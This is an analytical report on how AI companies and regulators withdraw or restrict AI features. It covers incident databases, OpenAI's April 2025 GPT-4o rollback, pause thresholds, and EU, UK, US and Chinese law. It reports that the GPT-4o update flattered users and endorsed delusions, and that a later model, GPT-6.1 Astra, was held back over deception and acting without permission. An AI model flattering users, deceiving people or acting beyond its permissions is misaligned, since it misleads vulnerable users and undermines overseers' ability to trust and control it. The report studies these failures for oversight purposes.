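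Two public databases try to track AI failures of every kind, and both depend heavily on the news. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which reports describe an incident and group those about the same event. By spring 2026 the database had 1,460 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, and that most of these contributors submitted articles they happened to read.

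The other database belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where it plausibly could have) and everything else. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues looked. The OECD does not verify the reports and expects them to cover only some of the world's incidents.

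The monitor adds articles to an event for four days and may record later coverage as a separate incident, which can inflate the count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the subject, three individual cases were left.

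The automatic summaries also contain mistakes. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million of the CCDH's images as non-consensual, but the CCDH did not measure consent. The OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* classifies the button as an incident on the grounds that harmful images had circulated, although reporters and researchers made most of the known examples to show that it could be done. Each case is a single entry, although the first involves millions of images and the second a tool that was available for about thirty hours.

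Entry dates are also a poor guide to when problems were discovered. The Grok entry is dated 23 January, more than three weeks after people began to complain. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reports can be dated days or months after the event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built on media coverage give too much weight to large, English-speaking AI companies, so both databases probably miss much of what happens at small companies or outside the English-speaking world.

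Neither database records how often people use a product, so even a complete and accurate count of harmful events would not give a rate of harm per use. If reports about a feature double in a year, the feature may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested in it.

Counts of reported incidents can misrepresent how fast a problem is growing. The AI Incident Database had 2 entries on self-harm and chatbots for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase, but Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of such conversations that went badly rose by about two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. They based this on OpenAI's published figures for how many of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%) and how often its models answered such conversations badly. They applied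 these figures to all chatbots and to the estimated number of American users. By their estimate, the total number of relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

These are rough estimates. OpenAI's figures on bad answers came from a set of deliberately difficult conversations, so applying them to every conversation about suicide probably overstates the harm. Other companies' chatbots may behave differently from ChatGPT. But the estimates would have to be many thousands of times too high for a dozen database entries to be close to the real number.

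For some products, there is a reasonable public measure of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the number of miles self-driving cars drive in California, which companies report to the state. For deepfakes, it can only use the number of people who have bookmarked the leading open-source programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is a poor measure of how many fakes people make. Companies have far better figures for their own features. If Google published how many pictures people made with the Earth button and what share of them broke its rules, outsiders could calculate an actual rate of misuse.

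## What made companies withdraw a feature: their own post-mortems

A company that withdraws a feature knows how many people used it, what its tests found and who argued against the launch. Outsiders can only guess at these details, and most companies share very little about them. OpenAI gave the fullest account after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The update made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

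OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company briefly blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but compared the longer second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), to a good post-mortem of an outage. GPT‑4o was a model, not a single feature, but OpenAI faced the same decisions about evidence that a product team faces with a new feature.

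### How the flattery got through

To train a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them on several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

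The finished update then generally did well in "offline" tests, which use fixed sets of questions. But none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec (its public rules for how its models should behave) discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Flattery mainly harms honest users, but the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly looked for direct harm by malicious ones.

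The company then ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users. A version that staff called HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the Times. This was weak evidence that HH was good for them, because people tend to like being flattered. A bigger test wouldn't have helped. If 55% of users prefer the flattering version, a test with 1,000 people measures that share to within about 3 percentage points, and one with 100,000 people to within about 0.3. Both tests would put the flattering version ahead, and the bigger one would make the company more confident in a bad decision.

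OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem in chat and left it out of the formal review. Reviewers need better tests if they felt only a vague unease, but more authority if they named the fault and were overruled.

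OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI nor the Times names the person who made the final decision.

OpenAI gave the testers' doubts too little weight. It seems to have set one doubtful result against two good ones, but the good ones showed almost nothing about sycophancy. The doubts were the only evidence on that question, so they should have decided it, or at least delayed the launch until someone had tested for sycophancy. An earlier warning had come in March, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into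 it.

### The rollback and the version it restored

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) described more serious reports of the chatbot supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from those OpenAI intended.

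OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, Fortune reported.

OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding, so users got a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI also adjusted GG's system prompt, though it later acknowledged that a system prompt changes a model's answers less than retraining does.

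The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases were not confined to the few days that HH was live, so they are a good reason to ask, before any rollback, whether the earlier version has the same problem. They don't establish that flattery caused the crises.

### Did OpenAI's new rules work?

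In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only an indirect measurement or a tester's judgement, and even if the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes, because it now thought there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

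OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Some improvement on a similar test was to be expected, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. Early A/B tests with real users are more convincing, with sycophantic replies 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

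None of these figures shows that a behaviour problem could stop a launch. The best evidence for that is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026 over deception and acting without permission. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had also improved by becoming less lazy. In 2025 OpenAI had let an improvement that users liked outweigh a doubt about behaviour, and this time it did the opposite. Deception was on the 2025 list of reasons to block a launch, but Pearl doesn't mention the list, and OpenAI had many other reasons to be more careful by then.

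Other evidence is less encouraging. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users were so upset that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to Futurism's *What Obsession?*. OpenAI's own test had just rated GPT-4o as nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Users' daily return rate was one of the measures that had favoured HH.

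TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, reports that some users find ChatGPT's flattery as bad as ever. The journalist's own five tests "told a different story", but that is far too few to settle the question.

### The reasons companies give

Other companies have published much shorter explanations. Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the attack that users found. In February 2024 Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that Gemini's developers had tuned it to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. Both men explained the fault but said little about who approved the launch or whether anyone objected. Google and Meta disclosed even less in July 2026.

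The stated reasons for withdrawing or restricting a product fall into five groups.

| Stated ground | Example | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Measured fault or harm | OpenAI's detector of AI-written text, 2023 | Its accuracy was too low |
| Breach of the company's own policy | Google Earth's image button, 2026 | Some screenshots appeared to break its rules |
| Expert warning | The GPT-4o update, 2025 | It should have paid closer attention to its testers |
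| Public anger | Meta's Instagram function, 2026 | It had heard that the feature "missed the mark" |
| Legal risk | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | It blocked access after a regulator's order |

These are the reasons companies gave, and the real ones may differ. OpenAI admitted only afterwards that its testers had been right, so their warning can't have prompted the rollback. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the update launched. The main thing that changed between Friday and Sunday was that hundreds of millions of people could use the update and many complained. Google also had its rules on misinformation before it launched the Earth button. Public reaction was probably the deciding factor in both cases, and the policies made the decisions easier to justify.

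Measured harm is the rarest of the five. The text detector's accuracy measures how well it worked, not how much harm it caused, and OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o doesn't estimate how many people the update harmed. Legal risk may be more common than the statements suggest, because few lawyers would want a company to publish anything that could be quoted in court.

Companies may also deny that there is a problem. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, started from 9,705 entries in three collections of AI incidents and used a language model to classify the reported responses. Many responses did not fit an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, so the researchers added categories for restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and "avoidance and denial". They argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the feedback that regulators and the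 public need. Their data come from one news article per entry and cover only what companies reportedly did, so the study cannot establish whether withdrawals reduce harm.

### Should withdrawal need less proof than release?

OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because the evidence against it seemed too weak, and withdrew it three days later without any formal measurement of harm. This looks inconsistent, but there is a good argument for pausing a feature on fairly weak evidence:

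1. If a company pauses a harmless feature, its users lose a few days' use, and the company can turn it back on.
2. If a company leaves a harmful feature running, people make copies of its output that nobody can recall.
3. When one mistake costs much more than the other, it makes sense to risk the cheaper one more often.

Suppose p is the probability that the feature is doing serious harm, H is the harm that a pause would prevent, and C is the loss from pausing a harmless feature. Pausing is better if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, if p is greater than C / (C + H). If H is nine times C, the company should pause as soon as it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the feature is doing serious harm.

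The same formula applies before launch, with C as the cost of a delay. C is usually lower for a delay than for a pause, because nobody relies on the feature yet. So a doubt that would justify a pause on Sunday would generally have justified a delay the previous Thursday, and OpenAI's mistake was to demand too much proof of harm before the launch. A reasonable suspicion of harm is enough for a pause, whereas a launch needs good evidence of safety. Withdrawal should need less proof than release only in this sense. The argument does not extend to removing a feature permanently, because the first premise no longer holds.

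A competitor or political group could get a useful, harmless feature withdrawn by flooding the company with angry posts. The company can guard against this by acting on problems it can reproduce, regardless of how many people complain. If it can recreate one researcher's fake bomb crater, that is stronger evidence than 10,000 angry posts. This test doesn't work for Meta's Instagram function, because people objected to being in the pictures at all and their complaints were the evidence. Meta would need to ask a random sample of account owners whether they mind.

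Users may also depend on a feature. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, warn that shutting down a model can break products built on it, and that in some industries this could lead to deaths. They note that Microsoft and Meta pulled Tay and Galactica within days, before other businesses had come to rely on them, and worry that companies will hesitate more as AI spreads. The potential disruption grows with time, so it is also a reason to pause early. A company can often restrict only part of a product. O'Brien and colleagues list options such as blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use a model, filtering its output and banning risky uses, while essential customers keep access or switch to a backup.

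Emotional dependence is harder to weigh. The people who wanted GPT-4o back had lost something they valued. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. Still, people's attachment to a flattering chatbot is poor evidence that it is good for them, and a company might do better to phase the chatbot out gradually than to remove it overnight or keep it indefinitely.

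The most practical objection to frequent pauses is that engineers will report fewer faults if every report takes their feature offline for a week. People also stop taking alarms seriously after too many false ones, which O'Brien and colleagues call the "boy-who-cried-wolf" issue. They suggest recording false alarms and setting a low threshold for mild measures, such as filters, and a high one for a shutdown. It would also help if a pause didn't count against the team. Even so, the objection probably holds for companies that judge their product teams mainly by launches and usage, and it is a good reason to let people outside the team trigger a pause.

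### Who can stop a feature inside the company

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that one part of the company be responsible for the whole process, and suggest a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks day and night. The response plan should state who can make which decision and what happens if senior people are unavailable. In one of their scenarios, a model starts misbehaving while the chief executive is asleep, and the leader of the duty team shuts it down without waiting for permission. The paper is mainly about catastrophic risks from models, but the advice also applies to a satellite map, because people use it at night too.

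They deliberately leave open how to divide the authority, but they give useful examples from other industries. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to pause production. Amazon adapted the idea to let customer support staff pull a defective product from sale. Vaccine trials are harder to restart than to stop. When a volunteer falls ill, either the company or an independent safety board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. This can be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its Covid vaccine trials.

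It is probably best to let many people pause a feature but only a few restart it. A support worker who sees twenty complaints about fake floods could turn the button off, and the head of safety would decide when to turn it back on. The head of product should be able to argue for a restart but not order one.

Developers have disclosed little about how they respond to incidents. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI says it has an incident response plan, and that employees, users, regulators or the press may alert it to a problem. It doesn't specify who can withdraw a feature or what would oblige them to, and it promises a written review afterwards only "if needed". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists AI incident response plans, including how to return to a version known to be safe, as work that organisations could develop. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident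 response* (2026) covers triggers and thresholds at the international level, and cites reporting rules from banking and aviation.

### A written trigger, with numbers

If a company writes down a trigger for restricting access before launch, it doesn't have to argue about when to act during a crisis. In a night-time scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, access is restricted automatically if users mark 3% of replies as unsatisfactory. At first about 15% of replies are faulty, but people see only one in ten of them because software handles the rest. Users therefore mark at most 1.5% of replies, which is too few to restrict access. An hour later 30% of replies are faulty, the share marked unsatisfactory reaches 3%, and the restriction takes effect.

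This assumes that everyone who sees a faulty reply complains. If only half do, the share stays at 1.5% even when 30% of replies are faulty, so the trigger never fires.

Forgers won't report their own fakes either, so the weather company needs a trigger that doesn't rely on complaints from the person using the button. Suppose people make a million pictures a day with "Tomorrow on your street", and the company decides that it can tolerate 1 misleading disaster picture in 2,000. Its rule might read:

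> Every day, a reviewer checks 2,000 random pictures. The duty officer turns the button off within an hour if 5 or more of them are misleading disaster pictures, or if an outsider demonstrates a dangerous fake and staff can produce one like it in at least 3 of 10 tries.

At the tolerated rate, the reviewer finds an average of one bad picture a day. The chance of finding five or more, which triggers the alarm, is about 0.4%, so a false alarm occurs about once every nine months. If the rate rises tenfold, the chance of an alarm on the first day is about 97%. Lowering the limit from five to three would raise that chance to 99.7%, but it would also cause a false alarm about every 12 days, and staff would soon stop believing the alarm. At ten seconds a picture, the check takes one person less than six hours.

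The rule also covers outside demonstrations because the daily sample would miss a handful of very harmful fakes among a million pictures. If the button accepts 47% of dangerous requests, and Google's probably accepted at least that share, staff have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least three times in ten tries. If it accepts 1%, the chance is about 1 in 9,000. The rule would therefore stop a button that lets almost anyone make a fake, and leave rare failures to the daily check and the engineers. With a rule like this, Google could have turned off the Earth button on Thursday evening.

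### Before a feature returns

Google promised stronger guardrails for the Earth button without saying how strong they would have to be. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors and red teams, before a withdrawn model returns, and a review of why the company missed the problem the first time. They also advise companies to allow for emergencies in their contracts, because a company that has promised to keep a service running can come under pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon. But they list the requirements for a return as an open question.

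For the weather button, the company could repeat the filter test and the cropped-screenshot test from the satellite map plan. The filter test would use new requests from the people who exposed the problem, and the screenshot test would use drivers as viewers. If the button passes both, the company could reopen it to 1% of users and keep the daily sample at 2,000 pictures, because a smaller sample would make the trigger less sensitive when sensitivity matters most.

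If the button fails, the company can fall back on the real camera stills, which nobody has accused of faking a flood.

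## What the law requires before launch, and who outside the company can stop a feature

A company can usually launch an AI feature in Europe or the United States without anyone's permission. Some laws require it to assess the risks first, and several allow a regulator or court to restrict the feature later. China is stricter and requires a security assessment before many AI services open to the public.

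### Which products need an assessment first

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) covers services that spread what their users post. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires their owners to assess "systemic risks" every year, and again before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, public health or children's rights.

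The rule about new functions requires the company to do an assessment, keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* says this "turns a product launch into a regulatory event", but the rule doesn't create a release gate, because the company can launch without waiting for a reply. The company also makes the first judgement about whether a function is important enough to need an assessment.

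The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 has a broader trigger, requiring a company to reassess the risk of illegal content before any significant change to its service's design or operation. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also reassess the risks to them. The Act applies to search engines and to services of any size where one user can come across what another has posted.

Instagram falls under both laws, so UK law would have required Meta to assess its feature for making pictures from public accounts if Meta offered it there and the change counted as significant. The EU's threshold for requiring an assessment is harder to meet, because a picture of a stranger riding a horse, for example, does not obviously pose a systemic risk. Meta has not said whether it did either assessment.

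Google Maps is on the European Commission's list of very large services, but Google Earth is not. Earth could be considered a system related to Maps, but the DSA is mainly about what a platform spreads, and the fake craters stayed in users' own projects. The British law might cover Earth because users can share projects with each other, but the assessment would be about illegal content, and making a fake satellite picture is usually legal. Neither law covers the weather app as long as its users can't see each other's pictures. X, where people would post such fakes, has duties under both laws.

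### TikTok Lite and the missing document

The Commission has forced a feature off the market at least once by asking for its risk assessment, though that feature did not depend on generative AI. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and users could exchange the points for things such as gift vouchers. The Commission worried that the programme would be addictive, especially for children.

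The case then moved quickly:

- On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment for the programme. TikTok didn't.
- On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to order a suspension. It gave TikTok one more day to produce the assessment and two days to argue against the order.
- On 24 April TikTok suspended the rewards in the EU itself.
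- On 5 August the Commission made two promises by TikTok legally binding, as it announced in *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). TikTok would withdraw the programme permanently, and would not launch another one to get around the withdrawal.

According to Decision Marketing's *TikTok waves white flag over ‘addictive’ Lite Rewards*, the Commission closed the case 105 days after opening proceedings, and it was the first case the Commission closed under the DSA.

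According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*, TikTok had not carried out the assessment or sent the Commission a report before the launch. Proving that the rewards were addictive could have taken years of research, but it is easy to check whether a company did an assessment before launch. This is probably the best argument for requiring one, even if companies write them badly.

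The case is weaker evidence of what the Commission can do to a company that resists. TikTok gave up a marketing scheme it had launched in two countries, and afterwards said it was pleased with an "amicable" outcome, according to Fortune's *ByteDance agrees to withdraw its addictive TikTok Lite app* (2024). The Commission never had to issue the suspension order or defend it in court.

### Five authorities and one chatbot

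Grok's image editing on X was a harder case because it produced millions of sexualised pictures and the owner accused critics of censorship. The table shows days since 31 December 2025, when the problem became widely known.

| Authority | Power used | Evidence cited | Days to this step | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | National block on Grok | Sexual deepfakes made without consent | 10 | Lifted with conditions on 1 February |
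| Malaysia | National block on Grok | Repeated misuse, and replies from X that relied on users to report abuse | 11 | Lifted on 23 January |
| Ofcom (UK) | Investigation under the Online Safety Act | Reports of illegal images made and shared with Grok on X | 12 | Open, no findings |
| California's attorney general | Cease-and-desist letter to xAI | Reports of sexual images of women and children | 16 | Unclear |
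| European Commission | Investigation under the DSA | Signs of serious harm, and doubts about X's risk assessment | 26 | Undecided |

X put the feature behind a paywall on 9 January, before any of these steps, but the authorities may still have influenced that decision. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had contacted X on 5 January and given it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X announced its second restriction on 14 January, after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its case. Journalists, victims and researchers were also pressing X in the same fortnight, so nobody outside the company can tell which pressure mattered most.

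Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest because a government can block a service before finishing an investigation. Blocking is also crude. It cut off people who used Grok for homework, and the Guardian reported that users in both countries could still reach the chatbot. Both governments restored access after X promised better safeguards, so the blocks seem to have served mainly as leverage.

Ofcom's case has gone slowly, partly because of gaps in the law. On 3 February it said that the Act limits its power over illegal images that people create with standalone chatbots, and that its investigation did not include xAI (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). Grok's separate app and website, which made the more graphic material, were therefore outside the case. Later that month Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok themselves,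 on accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Such tests are much better evidence than news reports, although X had changed the feature by then.

In October Ofcom dropped the parts of the case about children's access to harmful content, to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that accounts without proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this at once. This is the only fix announced so far in the investigation, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

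If Ofcom finds a breach, it has to send X a provisional decision and consider the reply before making a final one. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to drop the service, or internet providers to block it.

In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said it would check whether X had assessed Grok's functions and submitted a report before deploying them, the same question it asked TikTok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk. X may have sent a separate, unpublished report, but the omission looks bad for the company. Vergnolle concluded from the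 corporate and technical links between X and Grok that Grok was either part of X or a related system. On that view, X should have included Grok in its reports, even if X objects that it is another company's product.

Vergnolle also found that X had described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" in one report and still classed its spread as a "low risk item". This illustrates the main weakness of letting companies assess themselves. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* similarly criticizes the EU's rules for AI models for largely letting providers choose which risks to examine.

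The Commission got TikTok's rewards suspended in two days, but after more than ten months it has reached no decision on Grok. This is partly because TikTok chose not to fight, and because X had already restricted the Grok feature before the Commission opened its case, which made an emergency order harder to justify. Vergnolle adds that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to enforce the DSA less, though it is hard to know how much this has slowed the Grok case.

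### The EU's ban on "nudification"

Some politicians blamed the law rather than its enforcement. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the new rules, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. The EU filled this gap by amending its AI Act, and the amendment took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act applies to any company that offers an AI system in the EU, wherever it is based.

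The amendment bans systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. For a general image generator, the important part is the condition attached. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that never intended such images breaks the law only if both of these are true:

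1. The images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes to the system.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably, and to correct misuse that somebody has observed or reported.

This comes close to a legal duty to test for misuse, because a company can hardly know whether an outcome is reproducible without trying to reproduce it, and regulators can try the same prompts. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had asked for something similar in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026). It wanted strict safeguards and regular tests, but no ban on systems that people can misuse only with considerable effort, because no company can rule out every trick.

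According to its preamble, the ban does not cover partly nude pictures that leave intimate parts hidden. Many of the Grok pictures that researchers counted showed people in bikinis or underwear, so a large share of them would probably be legal under this rule if they showed adults. Other laws on privacy and harassment might still apply.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but the operators of such sites are presumably harder to find and fine than Google or Meta. The rule may therefore do more to change mainstream image generators than to close the sites that prompted it.

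### Labels, and the power to remove a system

The AI Act's labelling duties apply to far more features. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generative AI have had to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine for breaking this rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €35 million or 7% for breaking the nudification ban. The limits are lower for smaller companies.

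Google launched its Earth button on 30 July, three days before the marking rule took effect, so it would have had until December to comply. The extra time made little difference because Google already put a hidden mark in the pictures. The rule does not prevent a company from offering a button that draws bomb craters in Gaza, as long as the pictures are marked.

A second duty requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes realistic fakes of places and events, so a fake satellite picture can qualify. The duty covers professional users, such as a newspaper or a campaign. It exempts people who make pictures for personal reasons, and a propagandist is unlikely to obey it.

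The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the Act for features that a company builds on its own model, such as Google's button, and for AI inside very large platforms, such as Grok on X. A national regulator would enforce it for the weather app, which uses another company's model.

The office can demand documents, inspect premises, and order a company to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. Before it formally finds that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let the company respond. It can also accept binding promises, as the Commission did with TikTok. If a national regulator asks it to look into a product, it has up to four months to say whether it will act.

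For AI inside a very large platform, legislators made the DSA's risk assessment the "first point of entry". Officials can share information between DSA and AI Act cases only if the company agrees. This protects companies' rights, but officials could have to collect the same evidence twice.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, for example when an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk across the EU. It could use this power to remove a model that helps people make biological weapons. The power would be poorly suited to stopping a single feature, such as a map button, because withdrawing the model would also take it away from every other product that used it.

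### The United States

No general federal law requires anybody to approve an AI feature before launch. The privacy reviews required by Meta's 2019 settlement bind only Meta.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have voluntarily promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The White House announced the promise on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It carries out an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may have to start work before they know which standards to apply.

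An auditor with access to a company's launch records could count the features that launched without a review. But it is unclear whether the auditors will examine features or only the most capable models. A voluntary accord also gives nobody the power to order a withdrawal.

The government can still pressure companies informally, as it did in June when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. That worked quickly, but the public can't easily see what evidence officials relied on, and the company can't appeal a request.

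State laws regulate some features directly. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation harms them. Another Californian law, which takes effect on 2 August 2026, requires large providers of AI images to put a hidden mark in them and offer a free detection tool. Neither law requires approval before launch. State attorneys general can investigate after launch and ask a court to stop a practice. The letter to xAI was a demand that California would have had to go to court to enforce.

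Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request, to remove intimate images posted without consent. This helps with copies, but only one picture at a time and only after somebody has found it.

### China's state gate

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for AI services open to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a chatbot company needs to complete the filing before it launches to the general public.

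The 2024 technical standard TC260-003 sets out what the company must test. It lists 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to content that undermines the state. The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then samples 300 or more from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

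The Chinese test resembles the filter test suggested for the satellite map, which also used two sets of 300 requests. Its pass mark is lower, since a model can pass while letting through 15 of the 300 forbidden requests. A model that only just passed could have a true failure rate of about 8% on similar requests. But the standard requires companies to count wrongful refusals, which many published tests in the West leave out.

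The Chinese system also distinguishes between a model and a feature. If a model has already completed the filing, a company that builds an app on it can usually register the app with a local office instead of repeating the filing. This saves a lot of work, but the weather app might get the lighter check even though its main danger lies outside the model.

The gate also serves censorship. A model that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre honestly would have trouble passing, and statistics on refusals can't show how much harm was prevented and how much speech was suppressed. China's example therefore shows that a state can run a gate for a large AI industry, but not whether the benefits would be worth it in a democracy.

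### Days for companies, years for regulators

In the ten withdrawals and restrictions compared earlier, companies took a median of 1.5 days to decide after the first public demonstration. Regulators' fastest formal step against Grok took ten days, and their investigations take far longer:

- Ofcom's case on X had been open for almost 11 months by early December 2026.
- The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches of the DSA, two years after it had begun investigating. It accepted X's proposed remedies only in July 2026, as reported in Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).
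- The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and announced provisional findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). That took 31 months, and Meta can still respond.

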